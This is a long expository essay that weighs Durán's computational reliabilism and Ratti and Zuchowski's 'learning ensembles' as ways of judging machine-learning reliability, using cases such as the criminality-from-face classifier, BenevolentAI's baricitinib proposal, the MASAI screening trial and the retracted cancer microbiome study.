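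Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, built a simple classifier that appeared to recognise criminals but had learned only differences between collections of photographs. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one collection and 1,721 ordinary face photographs from another, and trained the classifier on 60% of them. It was 95.86% accurate on the rest. They then ran it on 689 photographs from a third collection, whose subjects they expected to include almost no convicted criminals, and it labelled 63% of them "criminal".

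Their experiment imitated data from a different study, in which Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy. Wu and Zhang had prepared their pictures more carefully, so the result doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network worked the same way. But it shows that high accuracy is no evidence about faces when every "criminal" picture comes from one kind of source and every "non-criminal" picture from another. Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study of this kind whose labels match its sources completely.

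### Which indicators the classifier lacks

Durán takes the case to show that technical performance alone cannot justify belief. The network met most of the usual technical standards but had no link to the scientific study of crime. In the 2025 paper, Durán calls accuracy the "incorrect" indicator for such a system, and in the chapter uses the case to argue that pointing to the network's inner workings would be circular.

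But the network also did poorly on the technical indicators. The sources of the data were not matched across the two classes, and nobody tested the network on a large independent set of photographs in which both classes came from the same place. A better example for Durán's purpose would be a system that did extremely well on the technical indicators but still deserved no belief.

Bowyer and colleagues describe a problem with the concept "criminal" itself, which belongs to Durán's second type. They consider photographs of one man taken before he ever thought of crime, after he decided to commit one, after he did it, during his sentence and after his release. Any choice of which photographs to label "criminal" implies either that his face changed at some particular moment or that he was born a criminal. The same conduct may also be a crime in one American state and legal in the next. More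 photographs or better-matched sources wouldn't solve this problem. Psychologists and legal experts, whom Durán thinks should have been involved, could have pointed it out before anyone trained a network.

Critics responded to the findings quickly enough for Wu and Zhang to answer them in an addendum, although Durán also writes that no scientific debate followed. In the addendum, Wu and Zhang admitted that treating convictions as the truth about who is a criminal had been "a serious oversight". (Durán quotes them as holding that their methods kept out "the garbage of human biases", but they had used that phrase to describe their critics' view.) So the classifier did receive social scrutiny, much of it unfavourable. Whether debate counts for or against an algorithm depends on how it comes out, so the mere fact that a debate took place is little evidence either way.

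The addendum contains a calculation that bears directly on Durán's definition. Wu and Zhang took the crime rate in China as 0.36%, the share of criminals the network flags as 89%, and the share of non-criminals it flags wrongly as 7%. In a population of 100,000 men, this gives:

- 360 criminals, of whom the network flags about 320.
- 99,640 non-criminals, of whom it flags about 6,975.

Only 320 of the 7,295 flagged men, or 4.4%, are criminals. In the original sample, where 39% of the men were in the criminal class, about 89% of the flags would be correct at the same rates. Wu and Zhang, who opposed any practical use of their work, offered the calculation to calm fears about it.

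If its error rates are genuine, this system is reliable on Durán's definition, because its outputs are true most of the time. It labels about 93% of the men in the population of 100,000 correctly. But nearly all of those correct labels are "non-criminal", and about 96% of its "criminal" labels are false. A program that labelled everyone "non-criminal" would be right 99.6% of the time. The definition doesn't distinguish the two kinds of output, although someone deciding whether to believe a "criminal" label needs to know how often that label is false. A reliabilist can deal with this by assessing each kind of output separately, over the range of cases in which people will encounter it. That would be enough to reject the classifier as a detector of criminals without any appeal to criminology.

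### Just a bunch of data analysis

Durán calls an approach "just a bunch of data analysis" when it treats an algorithm as disconnected from the wider body of scientific knowledge. The face classifier is the standard example. Durán thinks such an algorithm is unlikely to gain scientific credentials, however well it predicts. He compares it to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicted their positions well but misdescribed how they move.

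It is not obvious where most machine learning falls. A network that classifies scans as cancerous receives pixels and labels, just as the face network did, and its developers need not program in any theory of tumours. If integration means that the code itself contains scientific models, then many useful networks are just data analysis. The two networks seem to differ in their labels. A pathologist can examine tissue to establish whether a patient has cancer without consulting the scan, and medicine explains why a tumour would alter the image. No comparable examination establishes that a man is a criminal by nature, and no accepted theory connects crime with the shape of a mouth. On this reading, a good deal of knowledge entered the scan classifier through the choice of task and the labels.

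Durán allows that an output of mere data analysis may still justify belief if the algorithm implements scientific models or categories in whole or in part, or if the relevant community later assesses the output against what it knows. He imagines BenevolentAI*, a version of the drug-search system with no biomedical knowledge built in, which happens to propose a counterpart of baricitinib. Researchers shouldn't believe this output at face value, but they could come to believe it after fitting it into their knowledge of COVID-19 and running clinical trials.

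### BenevolentAI and baricitinib

Durán uses the real BenevolentAI as his favourable case. Its technical performance depends partly on best-first search, an established method for exploring networks of links. The method keeps a list of places it could explore next, each with an estimated score, and always opens the one with the highest score. For example, suppose a search starts from a disease linked to protein A, with a score of 0.9, and protein B, with a score of 0.6. It opens A and finds two drugs, scoring 0.5 and 0.4. B now has the highest score, so the search opens it next. This saves time because the search can leave low-scoring branches unopened. But if the scoring rule wrongly gives the branch with the best drug a score of 0.1, the search may end before reaching it.

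Durán counts the past success of best-first search in BenevolentAI's favour. As evidence of that success, Durán cites work by Marwin Segler and colleagues which, judging by its title, is about planning chemical syntheses rather than finding new uses for old drugs. Even a good search method can also find false links as quickly as true ones.

The second type of indicator gives the output more support. The links in BenevolentAI's graph record relations that researchers had already studied, and the system also draws on molecular profiles of the drugs. The physicians and chemists who took part in the work could connect the system's proposal of baricitinib with known biology. The drug acts on proteins involved in infection and also blocks JAK1 and JAK2, which help transmit inflammatory signals.

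The drug had been recommended because it blocks JAK1 and JAK2. In 2020, Favalli and colleagues, who were outside the research team, objected that this would also impair the response to interferon, which cells use to defend themselves against viruses. Patients might become more vulnerable to infections such as shingles, especially if their immune systems were already weak. According to Durán, Richardson, who led the research, largely accepted the concern about patients with weak immune systems. Research on the drug continued, and further laboratory tests confirmed the team's belief in it.

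Durán concludes that sound technique and sound science were not sufficient, and that scientific debate had to set the conditions under which people could accept the output. Whether this is right depends on the belief in question. The search supported the belief that baricitinib was a sensible candidate for testing, and the warning about weak immune systems does not make that belief false. No search of existing knowledge could settle whether the drug helps patients or which patients can safely take it. Beliefs about those questions rest almost entirely on clinical evidence, and here the real BenevolentAI is in much the same position as its imaginary counterpart.

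The case is also a single success. Supporting a propensity claim requires some idea of how many of the system's other proposals turned out well, and Durán gives no such figure. If BenevolentAI had proposed fifty drugs for various diseases and only baricitinib had worked, the case would still look impressive. The case does support giving more initial confidence to a proposal that fits known mechanisms than to the same proposal from a system that has no such mechanisms.

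### Necessary indicators without fixed weights

Durán holds that technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for justification, and that the same is true of expert knowledge and knowledge-based integration. Durán argues that they may be insufficient even together, citing a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Durán does not claim that adding the third type guarantees reliability.

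The necessity claim is hard to reconcile with the exceptions for mere data analysis. If later scrutiny can justify belief in an output from BenevolentAI*, then people can have justified beliefs even if the algorithm contains no scientific knowledge. Durán responds that the reliability then shifts to the human who reinterprets the output. That seems correct, but then either the output is justified without a reliable algorithmic system, which the definition rules out, or the human is part of the system. The second option is better and fits Durán's broad notion of a process. But it makes the second type of indicator much easier to satisfy, since a knowledgeable person can interpret the output of almost any algorithm.

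A related problem arises when a system works very well for reasons nobody understands. A network might predict a disease from photographs of the eye, and be right 97% of the time at every hospital that tries it, even though no known biology links the disease to the eye. The network is reliable at those hospitals by the propensity standard, but not by the necessity claim, at least until somebody ties it to medical knowledge. The claim would be more plausible if it were about how confident people should be that the success will continue. Knowing a mechanism would help them judge, for instance, whether the network will also work on children or with a new camera.

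According to Durán, indicators come in degrees, and none applies to every algorithm or establishes reliability by itself. Their importance depends on context, people's values and goals, and the habits of the community that builds and uses the system. Old indicators can lose their appeal as new ones appear. Durán also admits that indicators may conflict, and that the chapter gives no complete account of their order or weight.

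This leaves some ordinary decisions open. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two scan classifiers. The first is 93% accurate on scans from other hospitals, but radiologists cannot connect its outputs with anything they know. The second is 88% accurate and responds to features that radiologists already regard as signs of disease. Computational reliabilism identifies the evidence for each classifier but gives no way to decide which outputs the hospital has more reason to believe. Durán considers this flexibility appropriate because science continually revises its standards. A fixed formula would be implausible, but without even rough rules, two careful people could reach opposite verdicts from the same indicators, and the theory would not show that either had made a mistake.

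### Reliability in one place

Durán accepts the consequence that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He reports that it gave accurate diagnoses and treatments for patients in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark adopted it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgment. He attributes the mismatch to the habits and assumptions that go into building and maintaining a system in one setting.

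Local reliability fits well with a propensity view, because a claim about propensity has to specify a range of cases, such as "cancer patients in American hospitals". Watson is a less clear example of it. Watson could have disagreed with Danish doctors because it was wrong, because the doctors were wrong, or because Danish hospitals follow different guidelines and have access to different drugs, and we cannot tell which from agreement figures alone. Durán also notes reports that IBM exaggerated its claims for Watson, and the headline of one report in the references mentions "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. If such recommendations were typical, Watson was not reliable in the United States either, and its trouble abroad was not due to location.

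The Korean and Danish hospitals had already adopted the system by the time they had their comparisons. Knowing in advance which features of American practice the system's recommendations depended on would have helped them more. Durán's account gives them reason to ask, and experts in both countries might have known the answer, but the account has no specific indicator for where a system stops being reliable.

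### Programs and rules that people can read

Nobody can read the systems discussed so far in full, but Durán also applies the indicators to conventional software. The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses. Durán treats its poor testing, its cryptic error messages, and the operators' lack of adequate training in responding to those messages as indicators of unreliability, so indicators can count against a system as well as for it. Several of these problems have little to do with opacity, since an engineer could have read every line of the machine's code without learning how well the operators understood it.

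Symbolic AI lies between conventional software and neural networks. Durán presents computational reliabilism as a view about algorithms across the sciences, "particularly in machine learning and deep neural networks", and the phrase "symbolic AI" appears in the chapter only in the title of the Segler paper. Durán's earlier draft, which dealt only with machine learning, used BenevolentAI as an example of machine learning. The published chapter describes the same system in almost the same words but refers to "algorithms" instead. The chapter therefore extends the view to symbolic systems by using a broader term and giving one partly symbolic example. It does not argue separately that the extension works.

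The omission matters because the original argument began from opacity. Nobody can survey all of a simulation's steps, so something else has to justify belief in its results. That argument does not apply to a hypothetical system with 200 rules for prescribing antibiotics, because a doctor can see which rules produced a recommendation and judge each of them. It does apply to a graph as large as BenevolentAI's, which nobody can check in full. For a small symbolic system, computational reliabilism needs a different defence, namely that external indicators establish something that reading the rules does not.

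A rule in a symbolic medical system can be clear but medically wrong, and only evidence about patients will reveal the error. Readers can also easily fail to notice that a rule is missing. If the system's 200 rules never mention pregnancy, each may look sensible by itself, and the gap may come to light only when the system recommends a harmful drug to a pregnant patient in a trial. Someone who reads only the rules also can't see errors in the patient's record.

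Reading the rules also has advantages, though, especially when tests cover few of the possible cases. Suppose the antibiotic system considers 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient. These can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a trial with 1,000 patients covers less than 0.1% of the combinations. A doctor who reads the rule "never give penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy", and confirms that no other rule overrides it, has checked that the system won't give penicillin in any of the combinations that include the allergy, which are half of the total. When the rules are readable, it would be odd to rely on the trial alone.

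Durán does not say that anyone should ignore it, and the treatment of BenevolentAI suggests how close the two approaches can be. When explaining transparency, Durán describes how the knowledge graph lets researchers see why the system favoured baricitinib. Later in the chapter, Durán counts the same graph as knowledge-based integration, which is supposed to be external to the algorithm. A chemist who inspects the link between baricitinib and AAK1 and finds it correct has looked at the system's inner workings and thereby confirmed a reliability indicator.

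## Learning ensembles: an account for machine learning modelled on drug development

Nobody can inspect a trained network in the way a chemist can inspect one link in BenevolentAI's graph. Doctors face a similar difficulty with many drugs. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) use medicine's way of handling this difficulty as a model for machine learning, building on a parallel that the philosopher Alex John London drew in 2019.

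### Drugs and trained models

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. London describes much medical knowledge as associationist (it links a treatment with a benefit), atheoretic (the evidence for the link does not depend on a theory) and opaque (the mechanism is often unknown). Doctors are nevertheless justified in prescribing many such drugs, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better.

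The scan classifier has the same features, since it links patterns of pixels with cancer without any theory of tumours, and nobody can follow how it does so. Ratti and Zuchowski connect these features with familiar failures. A model may rely on a shortcut, which is an accidental pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. It may also be subject to distribution shift, where the data it is used on differ from its training data.

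Suppose a model learned early in the pandemic to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutated quickly, so these symptoms might be less common among infected people a few years later. Developers could foresee that the model would become less accurate if they knew that it relied on those symptoms, or if they could connect its inner parts with what doctors know about the disease. If the model is opaque and atheoretic, they may be unable to do either.

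London's parallel is effective against anyone who would reject a model merely because nobody can explain it, since by that standard doctors should stop prescribing lithium too. Theory can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and trials later showed they were wrong.

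The comparison is looser for testing. A drug acts on human bodies, which are much alike in Sweden and England, whereas a scan classifier's performance also depends on the make of the scanner and how technicians use it. A good result in one hospital may therefore carry over to another less well for a classifier than for a drug. However, researchers can test a classifier on a million stored scans without putting any patients at risk, and they have no comparable way to test a drug.

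### Intervention ensembles

Kimmelman and London (2015) argue in *The Structure of Clinical Translation* that drug development mainly produces information, though people usually think of it as a way of producing drugs. They write that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents", since a substance may heal, do nothing or poison someone depending on how people use it. They define clinical translation as the process that produces the information needed to use a substance for treatment.

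This process produces an intervention ensemble, which is the drug together with the materials, practices and limits that make it useful. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, sorts the components into three dimensions and specifies them for several treatments, including belimumab, a drug for the autoimmune disease lupus.

| Dimension | Typical components | Belimumab |
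|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Dose, schedule, route, other treatments alongside | 10 mg per kg of body weight, by infusion, three times at two-week intervals and then every four weeks, alongside standard care |
| Population | Disease, diagnostic criteria, age, contraindications | Non-elderly adults with active lupus and certain antibodies, but no earlier severe allergic reaction to the drug |
| Outcome | Endpoint, duration | Response on an index of lupus symptoms, over one year |

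In an early trial, the drug belimumab did not improve the outcomes that researchers had chosen. When they reanalysed the data, they found that patients with a malfunction in one kind of immune cell had improved on a different measure. This could have been a coincidence, because anyone who looks at enough subgroups and measures will find an improvement somewhere. The company then ran two larger trials of the same molecule, which enrolled only such patients and used the new measure as the main outcome. Both succeeded.

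Researchers look for the best value of each component, such as the best dose, and for the boundaries beyond which the drug stops being useful. A drug that protects the brain may work best three hours after a stroke, but a doctor whose patient arrives after five hours needs to know whether it is still worth giving. To find such a boundary, researchers have to give some volunteers a treatment that turns out to be useless or excessive.

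An untested boundary may be in the wrong place. Before the cancer drug cetuximab was licensed, its developers relied on theory and tested it only in colorectal cancer patients whose tumours carried the protein it targets. Later reviews of patients' results found that response to the drug was unrelated to that protein, so the developers had excluded patients who might have benefited.

Kimmelman and London divide drug development into exploration and confirmation. Researchers use small early trials to try many ensembles, then large late trials to test the few promising ones rigorously.

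### A generative analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote in 1966 about the different uses of analogy in science. In a predictive analogy, someone notices that two things share several properties and infers that they share a further one. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid noted similarities between Earth and the other planets and argued that those planets might also have inhabitants.

A predictive version of London's parallel would be that randomised trials should be able to show whether trained models work, since they can show whether drugs work even though drugs, like trained models, are associationist, atheoretic and opaque. Ratti and Zuchowski reject this version for two reasons. First, Reid compared objects, whereas London compares two complicated processes, and the "property" to be predicted is itself a method of testing. Second, even for drugs, the three features do not entail that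 randomised trials will work, and people know only from experience that they do.

The argument from experience is the better one. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so the groups will probably be alike in other respects, and a large difference in results is probably due to the treatment. This reasoning holds for a well-understood drug just as it does for lithium, so randomised trials of AI don't need London's parallel to support them.

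Ratti and Zuchowski call the analogy generative, meaning that it yields a research strategy. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the production of proteins as a coding problem after Watson and Crick published their model of DNA in 1953. DNA has four bases and proteins are made from twenty amino acids, so Gamow looked for a translation from a four-letter alphabet into a twenty-letter one. The coding analogy made it relevant that pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, which is too few, while triplets give 64. It gave scientists definite schemes to test, although it did not entail that cells use triplets.

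Generative analogies can also fail. Physicists have largely abandoned the theory, championed by Lord Kelvin in the 1860s, that atoms are vortices. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest that it failed because atoms have an inner structure that methods for studying vortices cannot reveal. They admit that scientists seldom write up such failures in detail. The published record is therefore a poor guide to how often generative analogies succeed, and people can judge the analogy with drug development only by whether the strategy it suggests is good.

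### The MASAI trial

Some researchers have applied the method of drug trials directly to AI. In their 2025 draft, Ratti and Zuchowski gave the example of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening that had only interim results published at the time. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

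Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings in women whose last screening found nothing.

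| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which they defined as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met this criterion. Because the interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported group also had 29% more cancers detected at screening, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

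The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Going by these figures, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the control group, or about 420 and 355 with interval cancers included. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra 65 were probably tumours that would otherwise have been found later or never. Finding such a tumour early may save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but exposes her to unnecessary treatment if it is harmless. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many of each kind there were.

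MASAI tested software, risk scores and radiologists together, so it fits the idea of an intervention ensemble well. It can't show how the same software would perform with different scanners, patients or reading practices. In November 2026, England launched its own trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

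### What a learning ensemble is

Ratti and Zuchowski do not think that people can carry the procedures of drug development over to machine learning unchanged. They want to borrow the practice of assembling an ensemble. A learning ensemble is a set of documented components that, within stated boundaries, give reasons to believe that a system is reliable. They distinguish two ways of being reliable:

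- Ensemble-reliability is the system's disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in the context it was built for.
- Use-reliability is its disposition to give adequate outputs consistently in a new context.

If the new context falls within the stated boundaries, the same components give reasons to believe that the system is use-reliable as well.

The 2025 draft defined a learning ensemble as components that lead a system to function reliably. The 2026 version defines it as components that give people reasons to believe the system functions reliably. The new wording is better because, as with Durán's indicators, evidence of reliability doesn't necessarily make a system reliable. A classifier would work just as well if someone lost the document recording that its training scans came from ten hospitals. Ratti and Zuchowski keep some of the older idea, since they still write of a learning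 ensemble "increasing the disposition" to be reliable.

Ratti and Zuchowski also do not carry over the role of negative results from medicine. They call clinical translation reliable when it mostly gives accurate information, so researchers who correctly find that a drug is useless have carried it out well. But their definition of a learning ensemble mentions only reasons to believe that a system is reliable. It does not cover a team that documents everything carefully and finds that its model should not be used, although in several of their own examples, better documentation would have led to that conclusion.

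A component can support reliability through a positive mechanism, which gives reasons to expect adequate outputs, or a negative one, which gives reasons to think that developers have avoided known failures. For instance, good results on scans from a hospital that took no part in the training are a positive reason to trust a classifier. Checking that no scan carries a printed label with the hospital's name is a negative mechanism because it rules out one shortcut the classifier could use. Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge that a negative mechanism shows only that a system is more reliable than it would be without that component.

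They list fourteen components in three dimensions.

| Dimension | Component | Ensemble-reliability | Use-reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Intended users | | Negative |
| | Hardware and software | Positive and negative | Negative |
| | Data provenance | Positive | Positive and negative |
| | Data quality | Negative | Negative |
| | Data specification | Negative | |
| Performance | Performance measures | Positive and negative | |
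| | Reports of uncertainty | Positive | Positive |
| | Explainable AI | Negative | |
| | Results for subgroups | Positive and negative | Positive and negative |
| | Justification of metrics | Negative | |
| | Justification of trade-offs | | Negative |
| Function | Justification of the purpose | Negative | |
| | Fit between outputs and the context of the purpose | Negative | |
| | Ability of the outputs to serve the purpose | Negative | |

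Nine of the fourteen work only negatively. The account therefore depends heavily on a record of past failures and is less useful for a new kind of system whose typical failures nobody has seen yet.

Ratti and Zuchowski drew the dimensions from three sets of guidelines for medical researchers. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the protocols that researchers write before a clinical trial of an AI system, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the reports they write afterwards. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of clinical prediction models, whether they use machine learning or older statistical methods.

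### Boundaries of reliability

The first dimension records the circumstances in which developers built the system, the steps they followed and why they chose those steps. It resembles the part of a drug's label that lists the patients and doses the drug is approved for.

Some of these circumstances concern users and hardware. Nurses who use software designed for radiologists may misread its output, and SPIRIT-AI warns that it may then be unclear whether the human or the system made the mistake. Hardware can also degrade unnoticed, so a system that ran well on the developers' equipment may fail on a hospital's older computers.

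Most of the dimension is about data. Under the guidelines, researchers should state where their data came from, why they chose them, whom they represent and what minimum quality they required. They should also state whether the scans are raw or have been processed by a particular manufacturer's software. A hospital with a different manufacturer's scanners then knows, before it buys the system, that it may have a problem. If developers keep retraining the system on new data, the hospital also needs to know where those data come from.

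Ratti and Zuchowski illustrate the danger with a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which examined systems that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. The systems relied on features unrelated to the disease, which probably reflected differences between datasets in the patients' position and the direction of the X-rays. If one hospital supplies radiographs of COVID-19 patients lying in bed and another supplies radiographs of healthy people standing up, a network can separate the two groups by posture instead of by signs of disease in the lungs.

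According to Ratti and Zuchowski, more diverse sources and clearer documentation could have made such shortcuts less likely. But if ten hospitals send only COVID-19 cases and ten others send only healthy people, the data still have the same flaw. Each source should supply both classes, which the sources of the face classifier's photographs did not do. Documentation would reveal the problem only if it gave the number of cases and healthy people from each hospital.

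### Performance

The performance dimension contains measurements, such as accuracy and sensitivity, and the reasons for choosing them. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to report results for subgroups too, as CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD+AI also recommend. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of a test's 900 younger patients and 60% of its 100 older ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, even though it is wrong for 40% of the older patients. A 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models based on three sets of chest radiographs performed poorly on underserved populations. Accuracy is harder to estimate for small subgroups, because a single extra error in a group of ten patients changes it by ten percentage points.

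Two of the components are missing from the guidelines, which surprises Ratti and Zuchowski. One is a report of the uncertainty of each output, which they count as a positive reason to trust the system. This seems right only if someone has checked the reported uncertainty, because a network that relies on a shortcut may assign high confidence to wrong outputs. The other is explainable AI, a group of techniques that indicate which inputs drove an output. If such a technique shows that a lung classifier relied on the corner of the image, developers have probably found a shortcut. Ratti and Zuchowski use explainable AI only to find faults like this, and do not treat a sensible-looking explanation as evidence that a system works.

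They also ask developers to justify their choice of metrics. For diagnosis, they suggest that sensitivity and specificity may be better, since doctors care about identifying both the sick and the healthy. For finding mentions of a disease in patient records, they prefer precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), because most entries are irrelevant and these two measures ignore correctly rejected entries. But many diseases are also rare among patients, so doctors often need precision as well.

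### When a system moves to a new clinic

Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its developers tested it in a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, and a screening programme now wants to use it on a population in which 1% do. As with the earlier scan classifier, precision will fall where the disease is rarer, and a general formula shows by how much:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

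| | Specialist clinic, 50% prevalence | Screening programme, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The classifier treats scans of sick and healthy people exactly as before. Yet in the screening programme about 85% of its alarms are false, even though its accuracy has gone up. Whether it is use-reliable depends on which outputs have to be adequate and for what purpose. If an alarm leads to a second scan, it may be acceptable that only about 15% of alarms are correct, because the disease is 15 times as common in the group being rescanned as in the population, but the system is dangerous if an alarm leads straight to surgery.

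The same happens with real systems such as IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives its sensitivity as 87%, its specificity as 90% and its precision as 73%, based on a prevalence of 24%. If only 5% of a clinic's patients had the disease and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would be about 31%.

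A learning ensemble can deal with this if developers record the prevalence in their test data and the new clinic knows its own. Developers could also state the boundary as a number. For example, someone who wants at least half of the alarms to be correct can use the classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity only where more than about 5.3% of patients have the disease. Ratti and Zuchowski don't calculate such boundaries, but they would clearly fit into the framework.

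The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they may not. A screening programme sees more early and mild cases than a specialist clinic, and these may be harder to detect. The programme would have to measure performance on some of its own patients to find out.

### Function

A system can perform well within its boundaries and still be the wrong tool for its purpose. Ratti and Zuchowski borrow the distinction between effect function and purpose function from the philosophy of technology. The effect function of an electric screwdriver is to turn screws, while its purpose function might be to hang a painting. A machine-learning system's effect function is usually to classify or predict, and its purpose function is the real-world aim that this should serve.

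SPIRIT-AI includes the example of a system that gives the probability of skin cancer as a percentage. Researchers have to say how doctors should act on the number, for instance by removing the lesion if the probability is at least 80%. Software that overrides a doctor's judgment should also meet a higher standard than software that only informs it, so a hospital can't assume that a system built to inform treatment can reliably direct it. This concerns use-reliability, although Ratti and Zuchowski's table of components lists the functional dimension as supporting only ensemble-reliability.

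They describe three ways in which function can go wrong.

- The purpose may conflict with what is known in the field. Detecting criminality from faces is their example, which they take from Durán.
- The output may not fit the context in which people use it. Mussgnug (2022) discusses AI systems that estimate poverty. When developers treat this as a prediction problem, they take an existing measure of poverty as the correct answer. People who use the estimates may have good reasons to think that this measure is unsuitable for their purposes.
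- The output may be unable to serve the purpose at all, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

Test data would not reveal any of these problems, because testing presupposes the chosen labels. The functional dimension is therefore the most useful addition to ordinary measurement. It is also the hardest to apply, since someone has to decide what counts as established knowledge in a field, and experts may disagree.

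### The cancer microbiome

Ratti and Zuchowski's most detailed example is a study by Poore and colleagues, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (*Nature*, 2020). The team searched for traces of microbes in 18,116 samples from patients with 33 types of cancer, using genetic data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Such data consist of short fragments of sequence, called reads, which a program compares with a reference human genome. The team classified the 7.2% of reads that did not align well with the reference as non-human, and matched them with a database of microbial genomes. Models trained on the results appeared to detect cancer with 95% to 100% accuracy.

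Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and concluded that most of the microbes linked with cancer had never been in the samples. Most of the millions of reads that the original team had counted as bacterial were human. The team had also transformed the raw counts in a way that created artificial differences between types of cancer, even for microbes with no reads.

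For example, suppose a microbe's count is 0 in every sample. A procedure meant to remove differences between laboratories turns these zeros into 1.2 for kidney cancer and 1.5 for every other cancer. A classifier can now use this microbe to identify kidney cancer perfectly, even though none of the samples contains it.

The first dimension, boundaries of reliability, contains two clues that something was wrong. Tumours carry many mutations, and the reference genome is a composite that belongs to no actual person, so a read that fails to match it may well be human. Scientists also knew that microbial databases contain many mislabelled human sequences. A human read could therefore fail to match the human genome and then match a sequence labelled as bacterial. Ratti and Zuchowski are right that information about the data gave grounds for doubt. But a careful description of the data could not have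 confirmed the problem, and would have raised suspicion only in a reader who knew about the contamination. Gihawi and colleagues confirmed it by going back to the reads, which they could do because the data were available.

The performance dimension did not reveal the problem, because an artificial difference that runs through a whole dataset appears in both the training and test samples. A model that relies on it therefore passes the test. Near-perfect accuracy on such a hard task might have made people suspicious, but developers also hope for high accuracy.

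The functional dimension gives a further clue, because many of the microbes the models relied on had no known connection with human disease, and some came from extreme environments where no human lives. Ratti and Zuchowski regard these as red flags, since the models' purpose was to help build a coherent picture of how cancer develops. The original title, however, suggests that the purpose was diagnosis, in which case a strange microbe would matter less if it reliably indicated cancer in new patients.

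Surprise is also an imperfect sign of error. In a later defence of their work, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Poore's team recall that scientists considered the tumour microbiome a "mirage" as late as 2015, until researchers found bacteria in more than 75% of pancreatic cancers. Scientists have good reason to recheck the data when an output conflicts with existing knowledge, but they would miss real discoveries if they rejected every such output.

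*Nature* retracted the study in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024). In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a study that had used the same data, after they corrected their methods and could not reproduce their results. A later analysis of 5,734 samples, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

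*Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rob Knight, who led the original study, accepts the retraction but maintains that the main conclusions are true. A 2026 evaluation, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, found many widely reported links between microbes and cancer to be unreliable but some to be sound. Its laboratory experiments showed, for example, that one bacterium makes oral cancer cells grow faster. Knight's claim and these findings do not make the 2020 models reliable, because an unreliable method can still reach a true conclusion.

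The case shows that the dimensions can organise an explanation of a known failure. It is weaker evidence that using them would have prevented the failure, because Ratti and Zuchowski chose the relevant clues after Gihawi and colleagues had found the errors. A fairer test would assess a few dozen new studies by their learning ensembles and check some years later whether those with the worst ensembles were the ones that failed.

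### Missing weights, thresholds and trials

Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge that their components are only examples and that much more remains to be said about building and evaluating learning ensembles. They do not weight the components, even though a system with no record of its training data is surely more doubtful than one with no record of its hardware. They also give no rule for combining a strong component with a weak one.

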